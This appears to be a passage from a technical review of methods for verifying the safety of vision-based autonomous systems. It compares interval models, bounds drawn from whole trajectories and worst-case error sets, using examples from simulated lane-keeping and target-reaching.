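*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* combines an interval model with a test of whether the model fits the place where the system will operate, since a proof about the model is useful only if it does. In the paper's simplest example, a simulated agent must come within 2 units of a target in under 100 steps without hitting either of two barriers, using noisy estimates of the target's position. The model divides the area into 576 square tiles, and its intervals, which have a nominal 95% confidence level, come from 200 estimates per tile. PRISM computes that the agent succeeds with probability at least 0.69 from the start position farthest from the target and at least 0.84 from the closest.

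The method checks the model on 1,000 new trajectories by counting how often each estimate occurs in each tile. Combined with a uniform prior, a tile's counts give a probability distribution over its true error rates. The method draws many sets of error rates from this distribution and records the share of sets whose rates all fall within the model's intervals. The overall score is the median share over all tiles.

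Four data sets from the original environment scored between 0.65 and 0.78, while ten from environments with biased estimates scored 0. The agent succeeded in every recorded trajectory in the original environment, but in only half with the mildest of these biases and 2.5% with the strongest. The comparison leaves out smaller biases, for which the paper's results were inconclusive about whether the model still applied.

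The median score can be high even if the model is wrong in some tiles, possibly those next to the barriers. The theorem that transfers the guarantee to a new environment requires the whole model to be valid, so the median score can't serve as its confidence level. The paper describes the minimum over all tiles as the conservative choice, but too sensitive to tiles with few data points.

The check also ignores the order of the estimates. If each tile kept its error rate but errors lasted five frames instead of one, the long-run counts would still agree and the model could pass. A tester could use the recorded trajectories to count how often an error follows another error in the same tile, and compare that frequency with the tile's overall error rate. With 500 wrong frames, a frequency of 0.8 is easy to distinguish from 0.05.

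The guarantee is also loose. In the validation experiment, the model puts the agent's success probability between 0.58 and 1, while the simulations put it above 0.995. The model thus allows a failure probability of up to 42%, nearly 80 times the upper limit found by simulating the agent. Finer tiles make the guarantee much tighter. In a separate comparison, reducing the tile width from one unit to half a unit raised the guaranteed success probability from 0.04 to 0.9998. The paper doesn't explain why the latter figure is so much higher than the 0.69 above, which also came from half-unit tiles.

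### Counting failures in whole trajectories

The most direct method counts failures over whole trajectories, not individual frames. If a tester observes N independent trajectories, each with failure probability P, the probability of seeing no failure is (1 − P)^N. This drops to 5% when P is about 3/N, since ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. If none of the N trajectories fails, P is therefore below about 3/N with 95% confidence. One failure raises the limit to 4.7/N, and two raise it to 6.3/N.

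Errors within a trajectory can depend on each other in any way, because each trajectory contributes only one result, safe or unsafe. But the trajectories have to be independent of each other. If a tester approaches the same car 1,000 times in one afternoon, the approaches may all succeed or fail together, and the bound of 0.003 wouldn't apply to other cars.

The drawback is the number of trajectories required. To show that fewer than one approach in a million fails, the tester needs 3 million approaches without a failure. At 5.5 seconds each, that is about 4,600 hours of simulated time, which could be split across many computers. On the road, with one stopped car every 500 metres, the same test would require 1.5 million kilometres of driving.

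Importance sampling, which Innes and Ramamoorthy used, reduces this number by making some events more common, but the tester has to know the original probabilities of those events. If the tester changes how often the detector misses a frame, the calculation needs a model of the misses, and any independence assumption in that model affects the result. The tester can avoid this by changing how often low sun or dark cars occur and running the real detector on the simulated images. The calculation then needs only the original frequencies of those conditions.

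A limit from whole trajectories applies only to the conditions in the test, but the tester can sometimes adjust it for different conditions of use. If the tester draws the conditions at random and no condition is more than c times as common in use as in the test, the failure probability in use is at most c times that in the test, provided that each condition is equally dangerous in both. For example, if c is 5 because low sun is five times as common in a city as on the test drives, the limit rises from 3/N to at most 15/N. The tester cannot make this correction for a condition that never occurred in the test. A new version of the detector or controller also requires new trajectories, whereas a state-based model lets engineers replace the controller and recalculate.

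### Worst-case errors at every frame

A proof can avoid probabilities by allowing the worst error at every frame. In the steering loop, the car's next offset from the lane centre is (1 − g) times its current offset, minus g times the current error. If the offset and the error are both at most D in size, the next offset is also at most D. A car that starts within D of the centre stays there as long as every error is at most D, even if all the errors push it the same way.

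*Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions* (Hsieh, Li and colleagues, 2022) calculates such sets for a simulated electric vehicle. A neural network called LaneNet finds the lane markings in a camera image, and software uses them to calculate the car's sideways distance and angle relative to the lane. The researchers divide the car's possible positions and angles into 40 to 160 cells. In each cell, they fit a straight-line formula to the network's average estimate, which may be biased. They then calculate the largest circle of estimates around that average for which the controller never increases the car's tracking error, a combined measure of its distance and angle. They confirm the result by running a program checker on C code for the controller and the vehicle's motion.

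This proof covers persistent errors because it allows any sequence of estimates from the circles. Hsieh and colleagues also keep the lighting and road type constant within each trajectory, which is more realistic than redrawing them at every frame. But the proof applies to the real network only while its estimates stay inside the circles.

To measure how often estimates fall inside the circle, Hsieh and colleagues sample at least 300 images per cell. A standard inequality then gives 90% confidence that the true share is at most 0.062 below the measured share. The share is above 90% in some cells but close to zero near the centre of the lane, where almost any error makes the car's position slightly worse. Hsieh and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter because the car is safe there. But a car that follows its lane well spends most of its time in those cells, so a complete proof needs a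 different argument for them.

They warn that the share isn't the probability that the system is safe, since the sampled states and conditions may not be those the car meets. The share also applies only to a single frame. By the union bound, if an estimate falls outside its circle with probability q per frame, the probability that at least one does so in n frames is at most nq. With q = 0.1, the bound for 100 frames exceeds 1. For a bound of 1 in 1,000, q would have to be 0.00001, and showing this would take about 300,000 independent images without an exception. The inequality that Hsieh and colleagues use is poorly suited to such small probabilities and would need over 10 billion images.

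Engineers can also bound errors over whole trajectories by recording N independent trajectories and finding the largest error in any of them. With 95% confidence, no more than about 3/N of future trajectories will contain a larger error. (If more than 3/N of trajectories exceeded some level, the probability that N recordings all stayed below it would be under 5%.) With 1,000 trajectories, the limit is 0.003. If the controller can be proved safe for all errors up to the largest one recorded, its failure probability is also at most 0.003 with the same confidence, however errors in different frames depend on each other. Seeing no failures in the same 1,000 trajectories would give the same limit, but the error bound also shows how much margin the controller has.

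The better the loop averages out errors, the more a bound that assumes the worst error at every frame overstates the chance of failure. Suppose the errors are Gaussian and the lane edge is 3s from the centre, where s is the typical size of an error. An error exceeds 3s in 0.27% of frames, so the union bound over 100 frames is 0.27. If the correlation between errors in different frames is 0.9, the car is outside the edge about 0.002% of the time, so the chance that it leaves within 100 frames is at most about 0.002. The worst-case bound is more than 100 times too high because a single large error hardly moves the car.

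### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | What it guarantees | How loose it is |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Union bound, np | Error rate in the frames the system meets | Limit on the probability of any error | Nearly exact for rare independent errors, up to n times too high for errors that last the whole trajectory |
| Burst bound, np/k | The same error rate and the tolerated gap | Limit on the probability of k wrong frames | 2.4 times the two-state chain's figure for p = 0.001 and a = 0.8, useless once np/k reaches 1 |
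| Average number of long bursts | Enough recorded bursts of at least k frames | Limit on the probability of a dangerous burst | 0.41 against a true 0.35 in the worked case |
| Interval model without memory | Intervals that hold for every possible history | Limit on any failure the model can express | About 20 times too high for ten misses in the low-sun example, often useless for long trajectories |
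| Model with memory or conditions | Data on consecutive frames, or images labelled by condition | Failure probability for each condition or order of conditions | Tight if the state includes every lasting cause, no guarantee otherwise |
| Whole trajectories | N independent trajectories in representative conditions | Failure probability below about 3/N if none fails | Can't show a probability much below 3/N, however safe the system is |
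| Worst-case error set | A proof for every error in the set, and the probability of leaving it | Safety while the errors stay in the set | More than 100 times too high in the steering example |
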